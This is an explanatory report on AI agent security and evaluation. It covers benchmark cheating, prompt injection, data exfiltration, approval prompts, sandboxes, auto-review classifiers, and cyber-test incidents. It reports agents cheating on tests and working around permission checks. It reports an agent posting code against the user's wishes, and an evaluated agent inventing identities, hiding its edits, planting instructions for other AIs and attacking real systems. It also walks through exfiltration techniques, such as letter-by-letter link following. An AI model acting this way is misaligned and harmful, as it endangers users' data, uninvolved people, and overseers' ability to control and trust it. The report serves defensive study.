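When an agent passes a coding benchmark task by finding and using an existing fix, its score is poor evidence that it can repair a bug nobody has fixed, which is what most people would take the benchmark to measure. The same behavior may be exactly what a user wants, since a programmer who finds an existing fix would normally use it.

Jain makes a similar distinction. Some tests are meant to show how well an agent uses everything around a real codebase, so broad access may be a fair part of the task. A customer may need such a test to predict how an agent will perform in daily work, but the prediction will be too optimistic if the test's bugs all have published solutions and the customer's do not.

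Changing the grading is harder to defend as resourcefulness. A user whose program fails a check gains nothing if the agent deletes the check. CAISI's server example is less clear, because an attacker who only wants to take a server offline may not care which method works. The agent has achieved that goal, but hasn't shown that it can exploit the vulnerability the evaluator asked about.

Evaluators sometimes create the ambiguity themselves. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that its Cybench prompt had not told models to avoid online walkthroughs. GPT-5 and o3 therefore broke no stated rule by using them, although their solutions count as cheating under CAISI's definition. The old CVE-Bench rules were too strict because they forbade looking up any additional information about a vulnerability. CAISI now lets agents download and inspect the target's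 source code, as human researchers often do, but does not let them look up an analysis of the vulnerability.

Unclear rules also make comparisons unfair, because models may interpret them differently. If one model searches for a published solution and another treats that as forbidden, the first may score higher without being better at the task. According to Transformer, OpenAI partly attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's unwanted actions in ordinary coding work to the model interpreting instructions too permissively.

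Clearer rules reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. In Dreadnode's tests, the strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. It cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight of the 22 models still passed at least one task by cheating. Four models cheated more after a warning. Methods of cheating also shifted from searching for solutions online towards probing the evaluation's infrastructure.

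## How file and network access can be turned against the user

The file and network access that lets an agent take shortcuts in a test can also help an outsider steal or damage a user's data. The outsider can put instructions in text the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, without breaking into the user's computer or talking to the model. This attack, called prompt injection, succeeds if the agent follows the instructions.

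### Instructions and outside text in one stream

A language model receives its vendor's instructions, the user's request and the result of every tool call as one sequence of text. The harness labels the parts, and vendors train their models to give a user's request more weight than a sentence on a web page. But the labels are part of the same sequence, and models sometimes fail to respect them despite this training. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models can't reliably judge the importance of an instruction by where it came from.

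Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form that expects ordinary data, such as a name. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but language models have no separate channel for instructions. Training a model to ignore every instruction in a document would not work either, because users often want an agent to follow a project's installation guide or reply to a request in an email.

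Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that attackers could also attack other people's assistants by placing instructions in material the assistant would later retrieve, a method the paper called indirect prompt injection. In one demonstration, hidden text on a web page the user had open changed how Microsoft's Bing Chat behaved when it read the page.

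Greshake and colleagues compare reading untrusted text with a language model to running a program from an unknown source. They describe several ways to deliver the text:

- The attacker publishes it on a website or in a code repository and waits for an agent to retrieve it.
- The attacker emails it to someone whose assistant reads their mail.
- The attacker tricks a user into copying it into a prompt.
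- A short first instruction makes the agent fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

The attacker doesn't need to plan every step. Greshake and colleagues observed that a model given only a goal might work out for itself how to pursue it. An injection can also do harm without stealing anything, for example by making an agent misreport what a document contains. In a capability test, such an injection could change the agent's answer and therefore its score.

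### Three conditions for losing private data

According to Willison, an agent can leak private data when it can access that data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can send information out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

Suppose a choir's secretary asks an agent whether a rehearsal hall still fits the budget. The agent can read the choir's folder, fetch web pages and make other web requests.

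1. The agent reads the folder, which contains the budget and a list of members' birthdays.
2. It fetches the hall's price page, where someone has hidden a sentence asking AI assistants to report the birthdays to another website.
3. It makes a request to that website and includes the birthdays.
4. It tells the secretary, correctly, that the hall is still affordable.

The secretary sees a good answer and no sign that anything went wrong. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the loss:

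| What the secretary removes | What happens to the birthdays | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Private data: the folder holds only the budget | The agent has no birthdays to send | The page can mislead the agent about the price |
| Untrusted content: the secretary types in the price after phoning the hall | The hidden instruction never reaches the model | The agent can make its own mistakes |
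| A way out: the agent reads a saved copy of the page and has no network access | The agent may try to send the birthdays, but the request fails | The page can still mislead the agent or make it change files |

The rule covers only theft, so an agent that meets just two of the conditions may still be unsafe in other ways. Users can also easily meet all three by accident, because the Model Context Protocol encourages them to combine tools from different sources. Even one tool may be enough. GitHub's official MCP server could read public posts that anyone can write, open private code repositories, and publish changes where an attacker could see them. An evaluator who gives an agent private test questions and open web access has also met all three.

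### How fetching a page can send data out

Fetching a page can leak data, because the agent's software sends the page's address to a server, whose owner can record it. An address can contain almost any text, so if an agent adds a member's birthday to the end of an address and requests it, the owner receives the birthday even if no such page exists.

Other tools can leak data in the same way. An agent can put private text into a search query, or into the address of an image that the user's browser loads automatically. A link can also leak data if the user clicks it.

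This is why Anthropic's page-fetching tool opens only addresses it has already encountered. Willison's collection *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes how the researcher Ayush Paul got around this rule in the Claude chat product in July 2026. The tool could also follow links on pages it had fetched, so Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and a message telling AI assistants to find the user's profile by following them. Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer to Paul one link at a time. The site showed the message only to Claude, so a person checking the page would have seen nothing unusual.

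Anthropic fixed the problem by stopping the tool from following links on pages it had fetched. This probably makes research harder, since the agent now has to find a linked page through a search.

### Leaks in other vendors' products

Researchers found a similar weakness in Salesforce's Agentforce in 2025 and called it ForcedLeak. Anyone could submit a sales enquiry through a public web form. When an employee asked the agent about an enquiry that contained hidden instructions, the agent put customers' email addresses into an image URL. Salesforce allowed images only from trusted sites, but the domain registration for one of them had expired, so the researchers bought the domain and received the data. Salesforce corrected its list of trusted sites, then stopped the agent from producing links to untrusted ones.

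Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, also limited network traffic to a list of approved destinations, which included Anthropic's own servers. In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor showed that an injected instruction could make the agent upload the user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Such a list therefore protects data only if attackers can't retrieve it from any approved destination.

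Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send emails to the user's own inbox without approval. These emails could contain images from outside websites, so opening one could send an attacker links for downloading the user's files.

Willison's 2025 list of affected products also includes Microsoft 365 Copilot (where the flaw became known as EchoLeak), ChatGPT and Slack. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of the problems on the list, usually by closing the route by which data could leave. The models could still treat outside text as instructions, so other routes remained for researchers to find.

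### Damage without an attacker

An agent can also delete the wrong files or clear a live database because it misunderstood a request. Willison treats this as a separate problem from prompt injection. It can happen when none of the three conditions is present, because it takes only a mistake by an agent that can change files.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives two examples from early versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. When asked to stop one evaluation job, the model stopped others as well. In another case, it posted internal code on a public website against the user's wishes. This exposed private material as a successful injection might, although nobody had attacked the agent.

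Agents also sometimes weaken the protections around them. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around faulty permission checks, and very rare cases in which it started other agents with the checks turned off. In these cases, which made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, the model was trying to finish the user's task. A rate just below 0.01% would still mean almost 100 cases per million outputs.

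### Measured attack success rates

An attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which an agent follows the injected instructions. The rate means little unless the reader knows who wrote the attacks, how many tries the attackers had and which safeguards were on.

The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to attack leading models. It worked with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and model developers to build a benchmark from the competitions, with 1,804 of the competitors' attacks and 37 scenarios covering coding, tool use and control of a computer screen. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models. The Claude models had Anthropic's general safety filters but not its special protections against prompt injection.

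The Decoder gives the success rates after 15 attempts:

| | Attack success after 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

The benchmark has only 37 scenarios, so one or two could decide the order of the last three models. In September 2026, Anthropic described Fable 5.1 as its most robust model yet on this benchmark, which implies a rate below 2.0% if the test had not changed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor on November 9.

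Fixed attacks may make new models look safer than they are. Anthropic notes that models used in the competitions usually do worse on the benchmark, because people tailored many of the attacks to them. Later models are tested on attacks written for earlier ones. NIST reports that attacks developed against robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. Choosing attacks that work on several models reduces this problem, but only new attacks written for the latest model can show how well it resists a determined attacker.

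An adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to what the model does, is a harder test. Anthropic used one in 129 browser environments. VentureBeat reports that attackers hijacked Anthropic's browser agent 31% of the time before safeguards, but succeeded only 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 with safeguards on. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded 5.9% of the time against even the best model, Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 later reached 0% across 129 browser scenarios.

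Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test Claude Code as it was on July 17, 2026. The testers used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of their 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, a setting in which software checks for injected text and blocks dangerous actions. If the attempts were independent, this would rule out a success rate above about 0.4% with 95% confidence, but they reused the same 72 scenarios, so the true limit is probably higher.

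Willison wants more independent confirmation before accepting that Claude Code is safe from prompt injection, and doubts that auto mode could stop every attack. For example, a project's instructions might present a malicious software package as an ordinary part of running its tests. The agent would only have to install the package, which could then steal the data.

OpenAI's figures are hard to compare with these. OpenAI reported a robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 against known attacks through connectors, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4. If the score is the share of attacks the model resisted, the share that succeeded rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attackers used the chat directly but failed more often when attacks came through tools and outside content. OpenAI describes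 GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why a low rate can add up

Attackers can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The term (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that every attempt fails. With a success rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success is 1% after one attempt, 10% after 10 and 63% after 100. Willison considers a filter that stops 99% of attacks a failure by the standards of application security, because an attacker will keep looking for the other 1%.

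Independence means that the result of one attempt tells us nothing about the next. Published results for two older Claude models show how far this is from the truth. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and those for Opus 4.6, in a test with control of a computer screen and no safeguards, from VentureBeat:

| | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
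|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula is close for 10 attempts but much too high for 100 or more, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed 20% of the time in 20 of 100 scenarios and never in the other 80. The average rate is 4%, so the formula predicts success in 98% of scenarios after 100 attempts. But attackers would succeed in almost all of the 20 easy scenarios and none of the others, or about 20% of all scenarios.

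The formula can also underestimate the success rate. An adaptive attacker learns from failures, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed than the first. It is therefore better to measure the success rate at several numbers of attempts than to calculate it from the rate for a single attempt.

Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.4%, the attacker would reach four people's data on average. But the users may all have the same model and harness, in which case the attempts are not independent. One email may then work on most of the agents, while another works on none.

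### Whether security scores depend on the harness

Lasso, a security company, tested how the harness affects an agent that carries out attacks (TechTalks, *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model*, 2026). Lasso ran five models in deepagents, an open-source harness, and in Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, the package that runs Claude Code's loop inside other software. Each agent tried to make simulated applications reveal their instructions, disclose private information or produce harmful content. Each combination of model and harness made 100 attacks, five on each of 20 missions, for a total of 1,000.

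The two harnesses had nearly the same average success rate, but the effect of the harness varied widely between models. Kimi K2.6 succeeded 22 times in deepagents and once in the Claude Agent SDK. *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) reports almost identical rates for Claude Sonnet 5 in both. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also had similar overall rates, but one harness was better at extracting instructions and the other at getting harmful content.

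Kimi's result is weak evidence about the design of either harness. The Claude Agent SDK is built for models that use Anthropic's message format, so Lasso put a translation program between it and the other vendors' models. The translation interrupted Kimi's tool calls, and Kimi's attacks lasted an average of 1.0 turn with the SDK, compared with 14.3 in deepagents.

Message format also affected what a safety filter blocked on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which hosted all five models. Across four missions, the filter blocked about 20 attacks by GPT-5.4 in deepagents and none in the Claude Agent SDK, because the two harnesses packaged the same prompts differently.

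Lasso also found that the attacking agents often misjudged whether their attacks had succeeded. About half of the successes they claimed were false (155 of 303), and they missed 30 real ones. TechTalks quotes Lasso as saying that self-grading would have reported a success rate of about 42%, when the true rate was 25%. However, the counts give 178 real successes, or 18% of the 1,000 attacks, so Lasso seems to have left some runs out of its percentages.

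*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found that the harness mattered much less. The study scored 60,112 answers from six models, tested directly and in three harnesses, on social bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). The choice of harness explained 0.5% of the variation in results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%.

| | Average change from answering directly |
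|---|---|
| ReAct | −0.8 points |
| A second copy of the model criticises the answer | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce, which divides the question into parts | −7.3 points |

The map-reduce harness often removed the answer options when it split a multiple-choice question. The model then answered the parts as open questions, and a final step turned those answers into a choice. Changing the question format alone can change scores a lot. Models scored 19.6 points higher on the sycophancy test with open questions than with multiple choice, although Gringras also graded the two formats differently.

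In another experiment, Gringras kept the format constant and compared direct answers with a harness that gave the whole question to three copies of the model and combined their answers. With multiple choice, both methods produced 772 safe answers out of 1,100. With open questions, the direct method produced 843 and the harness 837. The harness made almost no difference, but it never divided the question, so the experiment can't show that the change in format caused the whole 7.3-point drop.

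Gringras's averages, like Lasso's, combine very different results from different models. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. In both studies, the harness had its largest effects when it changed or interrupted what passed to and from the model.

The studies otherwise measure different things. Lasso tested how well agents attack over many turns. Gringras mostly tested answers to fixed questions, and only about a quarter of the ReAct runs included any tool call, so ReAct had little opportunity to change the result in the rest. Neither study compared how often the same agent obeys injected text in different harnesses.

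In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it controlled a computer screen, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered that rate to 57.1%. The tasks and attacks may have differed as well as the tools, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the harness. But they are a good reason not to apply a vendor's security score to another product. A company that builds its own browser agent on Opus 4.8 without Anthropic's safeguards can't assume that attackers will succeed only 0.5% of the time.

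## Approval prompts, sandboxes and network limits

Because models still sometimes follow injected instructions, vendors also limit what an agent can do. The same limits reduce the damage from the agent's own mistakes. Claude Code and Codex each combine several of these limits.

| Limit | What it blocks | What it misses | Who or what the user must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only or folder-limited files | Changes to files, or access outside the folder | Leaks of anything the agent can read, and damage inside a writable folder | Whoever chooses the folder |
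| Approval before each action | Actions the user refuses | Harmful actions the user approves | The user's own attention and expertise |
| Automatic approval | Actions a classifier rates as dangerous | Actions it misjudges or never receives | The vendor's classifier |
| Operating-system sandbox | Access outside a fixed boundary, by any program the agent starts | Harm inside the boundary | The operating system and the vendor's setup |
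| List of permitted sites | Connections to all other sites | Private data sent to a permitted site | Every site on the list |
| Restricted fetching | Addresses the agent makes up to carry data | Instructions on the pages it opens | The vendor's rule for which addresses are safe |

### Limits on files

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes three settings for Codex: read-only, workspace-write and full access. With workspace-write, the agent can edit files in the current folder, but its commands can't access the network unless the user turns that on. The folder's version history and Codex's own settings stay read-only, so the agent can't destroy the record a user would need to undo its edits.

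Claude Cowork offers read-only access, full write access, and write access without deletion, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Folder limits can fail when a link inside a permitted folder points to a file outside it, so the software has to find out where a link leads before it checks the location.

### Why frequent prompts lose their value

Claude Code originally asked for approval before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97% by August 2026. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are safe. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do push back when a decision seems worth their time.

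In a direct test, Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding project and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had little to lose in a test project, so people working on their own files may be more careful. The decline is probably real, but it could be exaggerated if testers who clicked through quickly also reached more requests.

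Harmful requests are rare, which helps explain the decline. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and each request takes ten seconds to read properly. A user would spend almost three hours reading for every harmful request, and nearly all of that time would seem wasted.

Many users avoid the prompts instead. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and about half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some shell commands in advance. A rule that approves every Python command lets the agent do almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data.

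Approval also fails when an attacker deceives the user. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste in a prompt that looked like routine work but contained instructions for Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeated runs. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access would have stopped this, because the instruction came from the user.

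### Automatic approval

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used auto mode by default. It handles actions in four steps:

1. File reads, searches and edits inside the project go ahead unchecked.
2. A classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision on most other actions, including shell commands and web fetches.
3. If it flags an action, the classifier reasons about it more carefully before deciding.
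4. If it blocks the action, the agent looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

The classifier is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the tools' results, so it can't be persuaded by the agent's justifications or by text in a web page the agent has read. A separate check scans the results for injected instructions.

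Anthropic published these error rates for an early version:

| | Cases | Quick decision only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of the agent overstepping, missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data, missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected that the action was dangerous but treated a vague request, such as "clean up the PR", as permission for it.

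According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode did far worse on a harder test of 128 ambiguous scenarios, missing 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of the missed actions were edits to project files, which the classifier never receives, so the classifier's error rate understates the risk of the whole system.

Codex uses a sandbox first and a reviewer second. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

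- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
- A second agent reviewed the other 720 and approved 713.
- Of the seven refusals, four led to a safer method and three stopped the work to ask the user.

Without Codex's reviewer, users would have faced 720 requests. In synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of cases of overstepping and 99.3% of prompt injections. These figures don't show that it is better than Anthropic's reviewer, whose 17% miss rate comes from real cases. Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead Codex's reviewer and warn against treating it as a guarantee.

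In the Trajectory Labs test that Anthropic commissioned, automatic review reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%. Attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time with permissions bypassed, so the lack of successful attacks in auto mode mostly reflects the models' own resistance. The attackers had tuned their attacks against an older Claude model, and other attacks may work better. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Johann Rehberger got the agent to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts.

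### Sandboxes and lists of permitted sites

An operating-system sandbox applies to every program the agent starts, regardless of why it was started. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing Claude Code's commands reduced approval requests by 84% in internal use.

A sandbox needs to restrict both files and the network. Claude Code's sandbox prevents changes outside the project but lets the agent read other files, so the network limit has to stop a hijacked agent from sending out any passwords it finds. Without file limits, the agent could alter the system to escape the sandbox and regain network access.

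Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Code inside it can access only the folders the user has shared, and passwords stay outside. This isolation also prevents companies' security software from monitoring what happens inside the virtual machine.

Anthropic found that the established isolation software held up but its own additions failed, including the proxy that let Cowork upload files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The repaired proxy checks the destination and also checks that each request carries the current session's credentials. Anthropic now treats permission to reach a site as permission to use everything the site offers.

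*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) tested this problem with one small set of tasks and one model. Some tasks required the agent to upload a report to an approved service, and some attacks injected an instruction to send a secret to the same service.

| Setup | Ordinary tasks | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox with no network | 18 of 32 runs succeeded | No observed harm |
| Sandbox, with a program outside it that sends approved requests | Uploads worked again | Secrets went out too |
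| The same, with a check for lines copied from secret files | All succeeded | Two attacks got through by sending the secret without the rest of its line |

All 14 failures in the first row were uploads, so the size of the loss depends on how many tasks need the network. A test with no uploads would have shown no loss from the same sandbox.

Permitted sites can also redirect an agent elsewhere. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) adds that strict lists produce frequent warnings, which people learn to click through. For its own staff, OpenAI (2026) permits some sites, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

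### Fetching only known addresses

Anthropic's fetch tool opens only URLs that are already in the conversation. This rule is weaker in applications that paste emails or documents into the user's message, because, as Willison points out, an attacker's URL in the pasted text then counts as one the user supplied.

Under OpenAI's rule, ChatGPT can automatically open only addresses that a separate crawler has already recorded on the open web. The crawler has no access to users' conversations. For any other address, ChatGPT has to try a different site or show the user a warning. This protects against leaks through the address itself, but a public page can still contain false information or injected instructions. It's unclear whether the rule alone would stop Ayush Paul's letter-by-letter attack if the crawler had already recorded a page for each letter.

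Both rules can make research harder. For example, an agent may know how a railway site builds the URL of the timetable for a particular date but be unable to open it.

### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes how the agent works so that outside text can't add steps to its plan. Suppose the choir's secretary asks an agent to look up the rehearsal hall's price and email it to the treasurer:

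1. A first model reads only the secretary's request and writes a short program: fetch the page, extract the price, email the price to the treasurer.
2. A second model reads the page and extracts the price. It has no tools.
3. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against security rules before each tool call.

A hidden instruction in the page to send the members' birthdays has no effect on the plan, because the model that wrote the program never read the page, but the page can still supply a false price.

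This protection lowers the agent's score. Singh and Srinivasa cite CaMeL's results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-use tasks with and without injected attacks. The agent completed 84% of tasks without protection and 77% with it, a relative drop of about one-twelfth. This is probably partly because the first model has to plan before any model has read the documents, which is difficult when a document determines the next step. CaMeL also used 2.8 times as many tokens.

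A comparison without attacks shows how much a protection lowers task success but does not measure its benefit under attack. Progent, a later system that checks each tool call against rules about permitted tools and arguments, lowered task success on AgentDojo from 79.4% to 76.3% without attacks. Under attack, it raised task success from 54.0% to 61.3% and cut the attackers' success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%.

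*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to teams of agents. Outside data can influence which planned branch an agent takes, but can't add a new one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that control a computer screen, though a fake cookie banner could still mislead them.

The results for command-line agents are less encouraging. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's central idea and Progent to such agents and found no clear reduction in successful attacks. Its version of Progent also cut task success by 64% to 75% on three of four models. The originals might do better than these simplified adaptations, but the small losses in task success on AgentDojo may not carry over to coding.

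Meta's approach is a design rule that works with any model. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

The third property is broader than Willison's, which covers only sending data out. A research assistant that browses freely can follow the rule by working without the user's accounts or files. An agent can also change configuration during a session, for example by researching on the web first, then losing its ability to communicate before it opens private data.

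If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision, such as human approval. This is the weakest part of the rule, because Anthropic's testers caught so few dangerous commands. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm warnings blindly, and that the rule doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes.

### What limits do to a score

Most coding benchmarks give the agent free rein inside a disposable environment. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured what happens when that changes. They ran 12 combinations of model and harness on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, three times each, at three levels:

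- The agent has administrator rights, an open network and a writable file system.
- The agent runs as an ordinary user, with nothing else changed.
- The agent also has a list of permitted sites, a mostly read-only file system and further limits on its rights.

Every combination scored 7.1 to 18.3 points lower at the strictest level and cost 16% to 167% more per task. Chance would rarely produce a difference above 4.3 points if 13% of outcomes change when an evaluator repeats a run, as on Liu and Han's coding tasks.

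The losses also changed how models compare:

| | Administrator | Ordinary user | Strictest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Gap | 10.1 points | 16.4 points | 21.0 points |

Grok's lead doubles under strict security rules, so a customer with such rules can't rely on the ordinary ranking. For both agents, most or all of the loss came from removing administrator rights. Many benchmark tasks may assume those rights, in which case removing them would affect office work less.

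Some of the lost points do not reflect the models' abilities. Seven tasks became impossible at the strictest level, which could account for up to 7.9 points of each loss. The grader also rejected valid solutions to two other tasks, which lowered scores at that level by about 1 point on average and could have lowered any one score by up to 2.2 points. Claude Sonnet 5 lost 18.3 points, so at least 8 must have come from other difficulties. The agents received no explanation of the limits and saw only ordinary errors when they hit them. Auto mode and Codex's reviewer give a reason when they refuse an action, which might help an agent recover.

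A score earned with full access doesn't show how the product performs for a cautious user who restricts access. In Codex, for example, web search normally uses stored pages, but full access changes the default to live results. Tight limits may instead lead a score to understate what the model could do for someone who removes them, a problem that matters most to safety evaluators.

Automated tests also differ from interactive use because nobody is there to approve actions. When auto mode reaches its limit on blocked actions in an automated run, Claude Code ends the process, whereas a user could have told it to continue. Wrongful blocks alone will affect many long runs. If each action has a 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked and the blocks are independent, a run of 200 actions has a 55% chance of at least one (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰). The agent usually tries something else after a block, but this adds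 steps and cost.

Few studies measure the same agent at several permission levels. Davidovich and colleagues believe theirs is the first benchmark study to vary the strictness of the policy, and earlier work mostly tested one protected setup. Among 92 papers on defences in *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), only 18 reported security, task success, token use and delay together. *Ajar* (2026) points out that task success alone can't distinguish a defence that permits only the necessary action from one that also permits harmful variants. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, so these results don't show how many points a web research agent loses when it has to use stored search pages or restricted fetching.

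## Open internet access during evaluations

Restricting an agent's access to files and networks can lower its score, so evaluators who want to measure the most a model can do often remove the restrictions. In cybersecurity tests, this has often meant giving the agent open internet access, which means it can affect people who have nothing to do with the test.

### Why evaluators open the network

The UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, explains why the institute gives agents open internet access during evaluations. AISI wants to know whether someone could misuse a model for cyberattacks, and a real attacker would have internet access. The agent also needs to download tools as it works. If it can't, it may fail because it lacks a program that any attacker could easily get, and the evaluator would underestimate the danger.

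An agent can download tools with access to only a short list of software sources, as in Jain's stricter coding tests. Realism is a better argument for open access, because an attacker may research a target or use online services that nobody thought to put on the list. An evaluator could build copies of some websites, but an agent might notice the difference, and the copies would leave out most of what an attacker could use. However, an agent told to attack a target over a real connection may attack the wrong one, and the people it reaches never agreed to take part in the evaluation.

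According to AISI, open internet access with the vendors' filters off was common in tests of leading models. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and acknowledges that it did not revisit this judgment quickly enough as models improved.

### The UK institute's incident in July 2026

AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. A cyber range is a simulated network, and the agent's task was to find a protected piece of data in it. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the vendors' cyber filters, which normally block dangerous behaviour. It ran seven models, 122 times in total, and later found 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the scope of the test:

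| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of these actions were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. It tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent harmful files and messages to real people and tried to plant instructions for other AI systems to follow.

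The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects.

The actions took place between July 25 and 28. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and stopped every run within about an hour. Until then, AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the agents as they worked.

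The internet connection was part of the design, so the agents did not break out of their sandbox. AISI mentions other causes of their behavior. The challenge was hard, and AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit how they used the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task's scope. But some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way, so the mistake does not fully explain the behavior.

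AISI warns that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and can't say how likely they are under other conditions. The public can't buy these models in the configurations AISI tested. It is also unclear when the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is building finer network controls into its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can block an action during a run. It is also adding checks that each task is solvable by the intended route and searching past evaluations for similar behaviour.

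### Tests that reached real systems by mistake

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested also reached Hugging Face's systems. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar regards this as mainly a failure of containment.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in its cybersecurity tests, all of which the same outside partner had built. Claude's prompts stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In seven runs, Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, whereas AISI's agents mostly failed in what they attempted. In one of the seven, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. In four others, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. That incident included bulk copying of user data and deletion of records.

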